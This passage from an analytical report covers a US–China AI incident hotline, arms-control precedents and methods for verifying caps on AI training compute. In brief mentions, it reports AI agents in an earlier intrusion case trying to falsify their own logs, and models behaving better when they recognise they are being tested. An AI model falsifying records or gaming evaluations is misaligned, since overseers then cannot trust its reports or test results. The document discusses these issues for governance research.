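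Suppose Beijing initially thinks the intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. The table gives invented figures for how often a government that caused an accident, and one that attacked, would send each message. The last column is the probability of an attack that Beijing should assign after receiving the message, calculated as the attacker's figure divided by the sum of the two.

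| Message from Washington | If it was an accident | If it was an attack | Chance of attack after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This was not us" | 90% | 80% | 47% |
| A denial with evidence that lets Beijing expel the intruder | 60% | 5% | 8% |
| A warning before Beijing has noticed anything | 30% | 1% | 3% |

The denial hardly changes Beijing's opinion, but the evidence changes it a great deal because an attacker who supplied it would lose the operation. In the Wuhan case, Washington could list the internet addresses the agents were using and the passwords they had stolen. It could also announce exactly when the company would shut the agents down, so that Chinese engineers could watch the traffic stop. Records from the data centre or the network operator would be more persuasive than the agents' own logs, since the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to falsify theirs.

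The early warning is the most convincing message, since attackers rarely report break-ins that nobody has found. It also depends more than the others on the developer noticing quickly.

### Whether the channel is worth having

Using the channel requires little of either government, and neither has to give up any capability. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He still thought dialogue could help each government understand the risks, according to VOA. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University has a more modest near-term goal, which is for each country to explain how it sees the dangers and what it can do about them at home.

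Setting up the channel also has some value in itself. The economist Thomas Schelling, who suggested a link between Washington and Moscow in 1958, later argued that establishing the hotline was to some extent a confidence-building step, because each side showed the other that it took the risk of accidental war seriously. Setting up an AI channel could likewise show that both sides take the risk seriously, provided the channel opens.

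Critics can reasonably complain that the two governments have settled little. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Defenders can point out that the 1963 memorandum left "emergency" undefined, yet Johnson used the link well in 1967. But Johnson learned about the *Liberty* from his own navy. An American official in the Wuhan case would depend on a private company, whose lawyers will want to know exactly what it must report before it reports anything. The firms that hold the facts therefore need a clearer definition, even if a vague one may suit presidents.

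Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. A useful warning could show Beijing how capable an unreleased model is, and a useful question from Beijing would show Washington which intrusions Chinese defenders can detect. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well the two sides protect such information. The missile notices are encouraging because they give a date and two areas on a map but nothing about the warhead. Officials could agree on a similar form for AI incidents that lists the addresses involved, the systems affected and the expected time of shutdown, but does not describe the model.

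A government could use the channel to lie. Before the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officials used a private contact with Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, to give assurances that Cuba would receive only defensive weapons. After photographs of the missiles exposed the lie, the Kennedys still relied on private talks with the Soviet ambassador to help end the crisis. Governments using an AI channel should ask for information that engineers can check, and treat everything else as unverified.

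According to War on the Rocks, well-defined arrangements for talking in a crisis are often better than none, even though they cannot produce stability between rivals by themselves. That seems right for accidents. A channel would help much less if one government had ordered an attack, and it could do some harm if officials saw it as a reason to run riskier tests.

The usefulness of a US–China incident channel depends largely on whether Beijing will answer, which the two governments can test before a crisis. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline have tested it every hour since the 1960s by sending each other passages of literature and other harmless texts. American and Chinese staff could run similar tests with invented incidents, at odd hours and without warning, and record how long the other side takes to give an answer that an engineer can use.

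## Arms control and the conditions under which rivals accept limits

Unlike the incident channel, arms control would limit what Washington and Beijing can build. No such limits cover frontier models, although several recent texts on AI safety can look like arms control agreements.

### Limits, declarations and pledges

Arms control must restrict a military capability that rivals have, and each rival must accept the restriction because the other does. It does not require a treaty. In autumn 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev publicly announced matching pledges to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear decisions is a borderline case because the two rivals named a use of AI that they would avoid, but neither seems to have given up anything it wanted.

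Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three reasons governments seek limits: disarmament, stability and advantage. Policymakers, Maurer finds, have usually pursued more than one at a time. Some Chinese commentators suspect that American safety proposals are meant to keep China behind, and negotiators do sometimes use arms control for that purpose.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made the most ambitious recent proposal. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. By the end of the summit he was asking them to "begin discussions" on one, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. The framework would include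 coordinated testing and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the summit was not meant to produce a treaty or binding rules. Guterres was asking for better regulation, and a state that agreed could still build any military AI it wanted.

Six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, initially backed the Paris Call of 9 November, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Two weeks later, Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as supporters. Developers promise to disclose known risks, build in ways to shut down their models and let qualified outsiders evaluate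 them, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French communiqué gave no timetable or penalties.

Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, that he had nothing against the declaration but it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Macron wants companies to accept its principles as a condition of selling in a market, which would give it some force. It still would not be arms control, because it puts no ceiling on any military capability and neither the United States nor China has signed it, although the US Treasury secretary attended the meeting.

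A UN resolution on AI drafted by Russia is close to the opposite of arms control. It explicitly excludes military uses, calls for wider access to AI for developing nations and opposes its monopolisation by a few countries and companies, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved the resolution in late November by 79 votes to 57. Britain objected that the text lacked consensus, and the United States objected that it favoured particular technologies, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The full Assembly is due to vote in December.

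The United States has opposed even talks that might lead to limits. In 2025 it voted against a UN resolution to hold exchanges on military AI, though it had supported a similar one a year earlier. Its delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

International resolutions that impose no limits can still prepare the way for treaties that do. In December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The resolution itself restricted no state, but it led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty seven years later, once both superpowers wanted such an agreement.

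### The Baruch Plan

Governments first tried to put a dangerous new technology under international control in 1946. In January, less than six months after Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to create a commission on atomic energy. An American group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, then proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material.

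The proposal barred states from running their own nuclear plants, so an inspector only had to find such a plant to show a violation. Where national plants are allowed, inspectors must work out what the owners intend, which is still a problem for arms control. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the proposal's enforcement relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

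President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. He wanted swift punishment for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and work out controls later. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

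Each proposal put most of the risk on the other side. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had a monopoly. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would destroy their weapons before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition blocked it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

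Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that radical proposals for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that this support can be tenuous and cynical. Some American officials were comfortable backing the 1946 Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons because they expected Moscow to refuse it. Secrecy also hampered the debate, since few participants knew how many bombs the United States had or how far Soviet scientists had progressed.

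Baruch's changes probably did not decide the outcome. Stalin had already ordered a bomb and had spies inside the American project, and he was unlikely to let foreigners own his uranium mines under either version of the plan. The failure still shows that the order of steps matters. A staged plan has a better chance if each side can stop after any stage without being much worse off than when it started. The essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) argues, as a further lesson for AI, that a single powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

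### Why inspection can prevent a deal

Soviet leaders also feared what foreign inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this fear is the main obstacle to arms control in general. They find the usual explanation, that states expect their rivals to cheat in secret, incomplete because it does not explain why states so often refuse inspections that could prove they are not cheating.

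One explanation is that an arms control deal requires monitoring good enough to catch cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting state gains a large military advantage. These requirements conflict because an inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

Invented numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 10 if caught. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth 10 × (1 − *d*) − 10 × *d* on average, which falls to zero when *d* is 50 per cent. To deter cheating, the rival must therefore be able to detect at least half of it. Suppose also that the deal would save the inspected state 4 by sparing it an arms race.

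| How the rival reaches 50% detection | Saving from the deal | Cost of leaked secrets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors throughout the weapons factories | 4 | 6 | −2, so no deal |
| Inspectors at the factory gate | 4 | 2.5 | +1.5, so a deal is possible |
| Satellites alone | 4 | 0 | +4, so a deal is possible |

In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, monitoring can undermine an arms control agreement by revealing the inspected state's weaknesses. The inspecting state may then do better by attacking, or by building weapons to exploit those weaknesses, than by complying. In the model, if monitoring revealed no weaknesses, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

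Battleships and aircraft between the world wars fit the theory well. The naval powers limited battleships without inspectors, because each ship took years to build in a dockyard and was hard to hide from spies. They never agreed on limits for military aircraft, which a factory making airliners could quickly start to produce. Inspectors might have solved this problem, but Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and ministers worried that France would stop trusting British promises of protection if it saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

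In Iraq, the same problem contributed to a war. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The office that hid the weapons also handled Saddam's personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while Washington was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide.

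Negotiators can sometimes reduce how much military information inspections reveal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The treaty both sides signed in 1987 had narrower inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to tell whether a departing missile was of a banned type without learning the details of the permitted ones.

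Coe and Vaynman's cases cover almost 40 per cent of all global arming over two centuries, so the obstacle is clearly important. But their model assumes that a state will respond when it catches another cheating. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the process. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the missile treaty in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019, which supports the complaint. In the invented example, if victims punish only half of the cheating they detect and the cheat keeps its gain the rest of the time, even perfect detection is only just enough to deter it.

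The superpowers had opposed aims throughout the Cold War but still limited some weapons. To do so, they needed only to prefer a particular limit to a particular arms race and to be able to verify compliance. This record counts against Trachtenberg's (2025) argument in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its rivals want to overturn it.

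### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires much less than the Baruch Plan would have. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, but they promised to negotiate on disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build them and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. In exchange, they kept the right to civilian nuclear power and could expect help with it.

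In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped by giving governments a way to show their neighbours that they were not building nuclear weapons, but it was not the only cause. American and Soviet alliances gave many countries less reason to want a bomb, and the United States put heavy pressure on allies such as South Korea not to build one.

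The superpowers could agree on this treaty while they were still racing each other because most of its limits fell on other countries. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that Cold War arms control was partly a tool for containing challenges to American and Soviet dominance. The inspections were also relatively easy to accept because they took place mostly at civilian plants with few military secrets.

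Enforcement has been weaker. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while a member, which led the agency to seek wider inspection powers. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and sanctions have not led it to disarm.

An AI agreement on the same pattern would have the United States and China cooperate to keep the most dangerous models away from everyone else. Both have an interest in that, and neither would have to slow down, so the race between them would continue as before. Other countries would want something in return for accepting such an agreement. Brazil and India joined China in voting for the Russian resolution against AI monopolies, according to 72news' *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), so an agreement that offered them no access to the technology would meet strong resistance.

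### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but provides for no inspectors. The lack of inspectors seemed tolerable at the time. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for biological weapons in a country with nuclear weapons, and they assumed other countries would see little use for them too.

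Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded the weapons programme it banned. Around 1973 they created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation making drugs and vaccines, to do much of the work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to visit the plant, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

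Inspectors might have struggled to find a secret biological weapons programme, because the same fermenters can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy its stocks quickly. When negotiators later drafted a system of inspections, the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats but would expose secrets of its biodefence programme and its drug companies. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the monitoring would have revealed too much to be acceptable while still being too weak to deter cheating.

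The Biological Weapons Convention is still worth having, since most members appear to comply and no government now openly defends germ warfare. But its history shows the risk of relying on a ban that nobody can check when one party sees a large advantage in breaking it. A promise not to build dangerous autonomous agents would have the same weakness if nobody could check compliance.

### The expiry of New START

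New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had much better monitoring than either of these treaties, but it still expired. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

New START was due to end in February 2021 but could be extended by up to five years. The Biden administration agreed to the full five years without conditions, although some experts wanted a shorter extension tied to talks on weapons outside the treaty, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because of American support for Ukraine. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but the two governments did not turn the offer into a new treaty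 before New START expired on 5 February 2026.

Inspection worked well enough for most of the treaty's life, so poor monitoring does not explain its end. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) asks why adversaries negotiate at all, a question that comes before how to enforce an agreement. By 2026 Russia was using access to its nuclear sites as leverage over the war in Ukraine. American planners were increasingly worried about China, which had a growing arsenal and had never been part of the treaty.

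An AI agreement between the United States and China could run into the same trouble with third parties. Other developers may catch up with the leaders in a few years, far faster than China built up its nuclear forces. A two-country limit would need an early review date and a plan for bringing in others.

### Dual-use technology and frontier models

Almost every technology that states have tried to limit also has civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) therefore argues that dual use alone does not prevent agreement. Its effect depends partly on how easily outsiders can tell the military version from the civilian one. If the two look alike, inspectors must search more thoroughly to find a violation. The effect also depends on how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy, because inspectors of a widespread technology will see more secrets unrelated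 to the agreement.

The table applies these two properties to older technologies.

| | In few places | Widespread |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Battleships: limits without inspectors | Tanks: limits with inspectors in Europe from 1990 |
| Military version hard to recognise | Uranium enrichment: close inspection of a few plants | Aircraft between the world wars: no limits |

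Finished frontier models, like aircraft, are among the hardest technologies to limit by agreement, because soldiers and civilians use the same products. To find out whether an army was using a model to choose targets, inspectors would have to look inside its headquarters, which no army would allow.

Training an advanced AI model resembles enriching uranium. Its purpose is hard to recognise, but the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips, and only a few companies can afford them. If a cap on computation covered every large run, whatever its purpose, inspectors would not need to distinguish military from civilian work, just as inspectors under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would not have needed to judge what a nuclear plant was for.

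Coe and Vaynman mention a similar idea for the years between the wars, a ban on all motor vehicles, civilian and military, which would have been easy to check but very expensive for the great powers' economies. A cap on the largest training runs would cost far less, since people could keep using existing models. It would still mean giving up or delaying whatever medicines and discoveries the next models would have produced, and companies and governments disagree about how much those are worth.

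The cap would also have to satisfy the security requirement. An inspector in a data centre might learn how a company trains its models, or come across military work on the same machines. If a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) leaked, a rival could copy years of work. States could reduce these risks by keeping military computing in separate buildings and choosing inspection methods that reveal little. They could also use a neutral inspectorate, though any target of American intelligence will be suspicious of one because the CIA used inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence.

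### Is AI arms control infeasible?

Past agreements have dealt, with varying success, with each of the problems that sceptics can cite to argue that no limit on AI could hold. Sceptics can argue that governments will not restrict a technology their economies depend on, and could not see violations if they did, because software has no visible form. They can add that the technology changes faster than diplomats can write rules, that private companies own most of it, and that a country that cheats may gain dominance over every other.

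Nuclear energy shows that an agreement can limit the dangerous uses of a technology while allowing civilian ones. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to a few per cent for a power station or to about 90 per cent for a bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran let it keep enriching uranium but capped the level at 3.67 per cent, and inspectors reported that Iran was complying until after the United States withdrew in 2018. An AI agreement could likewise leave ordinary uses alone and restrict a few dangerous activities, such as handing AI research over entirely to AI.

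Nuclear negotiators also struggled to limit what they could not see. Satellites in 1972 could not count the warheads inside missiles, so the first strategic arms agreement between the superpowers limited launchers, such as silos and submarine tubes. For AI, states could count chips and data centres. But limits on a substitute can fail. Both superpowers put more warheads on each missile, and their arsenals grew while the number of launchers stayed within the limits. Similarly, AI developers find ways to train better models with the same computation, so a fixed cap on computation would restrict them less each year.

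The negotiators of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention planned for rapid change. It bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including chemicals not yet invented, and separately lists substances that states must declare. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, members added that family of chemicals to the list the following year. This was quick for diplomats, but an AI developer can release several models in that time. Technical staff would need to be able to adjust an AI limit without a new round of negotiation.

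The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that arms control can work when private companies own the technology. Its inspectors regularly visit commercial chemical plants, and the American chemical industry supported the treaty. AI companies have more to lose, because a cap on frontier training would restrict the main product of the companies it covered, whereas chemical firms earned almost nothing from nerve agents. Some AI companies might accept a cap if their competitors had to accept it too, which no company can arrange alone.

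Limits are hardest to maintain when cheating offers a large gain. In the earlier example, where successful cheating gained 10, the chance of detection had to reach 50 per cent. If cheating gains 90 and the penalty stays at 10, that chance must reach 90 per cent. The nearest precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which both superpowers agreed not to build nationwide defences against missiles. The temptation to cheat was large because a working defence might have let its owner strike first and survive. The treaty lasted 30 years, partly because such defences needed huge radars that took years to build. The United States spotted an illegal one by satellite near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, before it was finished, and Moscow eventually agreed to dismantle it.

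Secret AI research may give rivals much less warning than the construction of a missile-defense radar. But a state that cheated on an AI agreement might lose control of what it built, a risk that a missile shield would not have posed. If cheating gave the state an even chance of gaining 90 units of benefit or losing 90 through loss of control, it would be worth nothing on average, even if nobody detected it. States would need less monitoring if their leaders believed that the danger was this great, but Hegseth's AI strategy treats delay as the larger risk.

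Each of these precedents overcame only one or two of the difficulties. They support narrow limits on a few large, visible activities much better than they support a general ban on military AI, which would require inspectors to check ordinary software in every headquarters.

### Doubts about the nuclear comparison

Some scholars think nuclear history is the wrong guide for AI. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has compared AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a weapon, and nobody negotiated a treaty on electricity. In 2023 Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British research institute, published a commentary titled *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*.

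AI models are physically very different from nuclear material. Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them as often as they like, which is impossible with plutonium, and inspectors cannot recall a model that its developer has released openly. The nuclear comparison works better for advanced chips, which few companies can make and which inspectors could in principle count. It is also more useful for understanding the politics than the technology. The 1946 quarrel over who should disarm first did not depend on the properties of uranium, and the United States and China could easily have the same quarrel over training runs.

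When governments negotiated over nuclear weapons in 1946, everyone understood the danger because the weapons had already destroyed cities. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes extracts from a study of the Baruch Plan, which notes that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments try to control them. Even after Hiroshima, governments took more than two decades to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

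## Verification of limits on AI

How well one government could check another's compliance with an AI agreement depends mostly on what the agreement limits. The United States and China might one day discuss capping any training run at 10²⁶ operations, requiring developers to test each frontier model for dangerous abilities before release, or banning armies from letting AI choose human targets.

### What inspectors would have to check

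*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, says inspectors must confirm both that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is and that the state has no undeclared computing it could use to break the rules.

A training cap is the easiest of the three to observe because a large run takes so much equipment. The number of chips it needs is

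chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds available)

A good chip might deliver 400 trillion (4 × 10¹⁴) useful operations a second. That is about a fifth of the rated maximum of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 such chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). At roughly a kilowatt each, they would draw about 32 megawatts (MW).

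A duty to test is harder to check. Inspectors could compare digital fingerprints to confirm that a company released the same model it tested. An untested public model would also be easy to spot, but a company or an army could use a model internally for months without releasing it. Test results may also mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, the strongest, Claude Fable 5.2, scored highest for awareness that it was being evaluated, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's internal data.

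In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) would ideally want states to approve a safety case, a developer's reasoned argument that a model is safe. They instead analyse caps on training computation, a proxy for safety, because they think AI safety is too poorly understood for such approval.

A ban on a military use of AI is the hardest limit to verify. A drone that picks its own targets may need only one chip, and its operators can change its software in minutes. Baker and colleagues restrict their proposals to computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, which is far more than the drone needs. Inspectors would have to read the drone's code and find a way to confirm that nobody replaced it after they left.

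In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial way to verify that humans control attacks. An army would keep a sealed record of each attack, including the operator's decision, and publish only a digital fingerprint of the record. If another state questioned an attack, the army would open that one record, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered it. This could help settle a dispute about a known strike, but it would not reveal an attack that the army never recorded or show how much the operator understood.

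*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) treats secrecy as central to verification in general. Every army that has targeting software keeps it a state secret.

### Satellites and electricity records

A government can start looking for data centres without the other side's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that satellites work well for detecting sites as small as about 10,000 H100s, or 10 MW. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres.

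The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 MW but missed four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

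Electricity records can corroborate the pictures, since a data centre draws a high and nearly constant load. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do too, and US officials have identified 137 such mines. An inspector would also need the local utility's cooperation, and a site with its own generators might not appear in the utility's records.

The 32,000-chip run is well above the satellite detection limit, but a developer could evade detection by using 10,000 chips and training for about 290 days instead of 90. Satellite images also cannot show whether a data centre is training a model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather.

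### A registry of chips

A chip registry would record each advanced chip when it leaves the factory and every later change of owner or location. It is feasible because few companies make the chips and the equipment they require. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking could cover nearly all new chips, and that governments could halt production altogether if tracking failed.

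The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A hidden 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would need only about 3 per cent of that million.

Nobody has shown that such a hoard exists, and assembling 32,000 of the missing chips in one building without anyone noticing would be difficult. If the registry recorded every new chip, inspectors would have to search for hidden ones only once, at the start of the agreement, and the problem would shrink as those chips wore out or became obsolete.

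Some checks of this kind could begin soon. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspections of data centres as relatively established, along with comparisons between a buyer's declared use of chips and its normal business. It classes audits of how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer as new but possible with existing tools. The paper presents export enforcement as a trial for later AI agreements, but Chinese officials may not accept as neutral a system that Americans first built to keep chips from China.

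### Inside the data centre

Inspectors on site can count the chips, match serial numbers to the registry, look at the cabling and install cameras and seals. They cannot see what the chips are computing or what they computed last month, so they also need records and a way to check that the records are true.

One method is to repeat part of the work. During a training run, the owner saves copies of the model at regular intervals, together with the data and code used between them. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, rerun them on computers that both sides trust, and see whether they get the same result. If a fraction *p* of the intervals are false and inspectors rerun *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is

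1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the owner divides the run into 10,000 intervals and falsifies 1 per cent of them, rerunning 300 intervals gives a 95 per cent chance of catching the fraud. This takes 3 per cent of the original computation, or the work of nearly 1,000 chips for 90 days. An owner who falsified only five intervals would have a 14 per cent chance of being caught, but could hide very little work in them.

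The calculation assumes that a rerun gives exactly the same result, but real chips can give slightly different results each time. It also assumes that the owner cannot write code or data that pass the check while concealing something else. Baker and colleagues list both as problems that need research.

Reruns check only the work that an owner declares. Inspectors could look for undeclared work in the same building by attaching sensors that measure the power each group of chips uses. If the declared jobs should take half the building's capacity but the sensors show it running at full capacity, the owner has to explain the difference. An owner could falsely account for the extra power by declaring deliberately wasteful programs, so inspectors also need good estimates of how much power an efficient version of each job would use.

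Network taps would give more detail by copying the data that pass between chips and checking them confidentially against the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement that records the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. This provides raw evidence about what the computers did without requiring a processor that both sides trust. It is not designed to find undeclared chips elsewhere.

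The most detailed records could come from the chips themselves. Many already have security features that check their software when they start or shield data during processing, and future versions might log their own activity for inspectors. But Beijing and Washington would each suspect a back door in chips designed in the other's country. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may need replacing. They also want several parties to approve any use of a monitoring system that can switch chips off, since otherwise one government could use it against the other's industry.

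Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is hopeful that new tools can make compliance credible without exposing secrets. That is plausible for devices, but a recent case shows how hard it is to share what people learn inside a company. In October 2026, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had invited the reviewers and gave them a high level of access, but it then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions and roughly describe what was missing, but a foreign government would have to trust METR about the evidence it could not see.

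### People who know

A large secret project needs engineers, electricians, managers and guards, any of whom may disclose it. Baker and colleagues propose protected whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. These are the only methods that could reveal both hidden data centres and what visible ones are used for.

If 100 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will. Both the 1 per cent figure and the assumption of independence are optimistic. A state can lower the chance of a report by choosing staff who believe in the project, and the chances are not independent because fear and loyalty affect everyone in a secret programme at once. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its huge biological weapons programme for about 16 years.

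### Which methods are ready

| Method | State of readiness |
|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | In use |
| Electricity records | Exist, but a rival's utilities would have to share them |
| Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Could start with little preparation |
| Video and on-site inspection | Have precedents, but need an agreement on access |
| Chip registry | Technically feasible; no international one exists |
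| Reruns of declared work | Need research on errors and deception, and trusted computers |
| Network taps and power sensors | Need design, manufacture and hostile testing |
| Logging by the chips | Needs new secure designs that chipmakers adopt |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the devices and the chip features until engineers improve them substantially, and they give no date for that. New designs would probably take years to pass testing by rival governments, enter production and replace older chips.

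The methods are more useful together, because someone who evades the power sensors may still have to evade the network taps, falsify the registry and deceive several hundred employees. But nearly all the engineering effort concerns data centres that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that they gave much less attention to hidden data centres.

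### A cap that shrinks every year

Epoch AI compares models' measured capabilities with their training computation to estimate how quickly training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the improvement at about sixfold a year.

At that rate, a developer that needed 32,000 chips for 90 days this year would need about 5,400 next year for a model of the same ability, and about 900 the year after. Power demand would fall from 32 MW to 5.4 MW and then to 0.9 MW. Within one year the project would be too small for satellites to find reliably.

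If negotiators lowered the cap to keep up, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. The table applies the earlier formula to limits already proposed or enacted.

| Operations in one run | Where the figure appears | Chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | A ban in two proposals from 2025 | 320,000 | 320 MW |
| 10²⁶ | A trigger for safety duties in California and New York | 32,000 | 32 MW |
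| 10²⁵ | A trigger for US rules that Anthropic favours | 3,200 | 3.2 MW |
| 10²⁴ | A ban in MIRI's draft treaty | 320 | 0.3 MW |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that governments enforcing a halt would want to know where AI chips are, how people use them and what the resulting models can do. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty would monitor even groups of 16 H100 chips. Satellites could not find groups that small, so the treaty would require chips to be gathered in monitored buildings with inspectors present, and any that nobody could verify to be switched off. This is more consistent than a low cap with weak monitoring, but it would bring inspectors into much of the ordinary computing industry.

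#### Kaplan's disclosure

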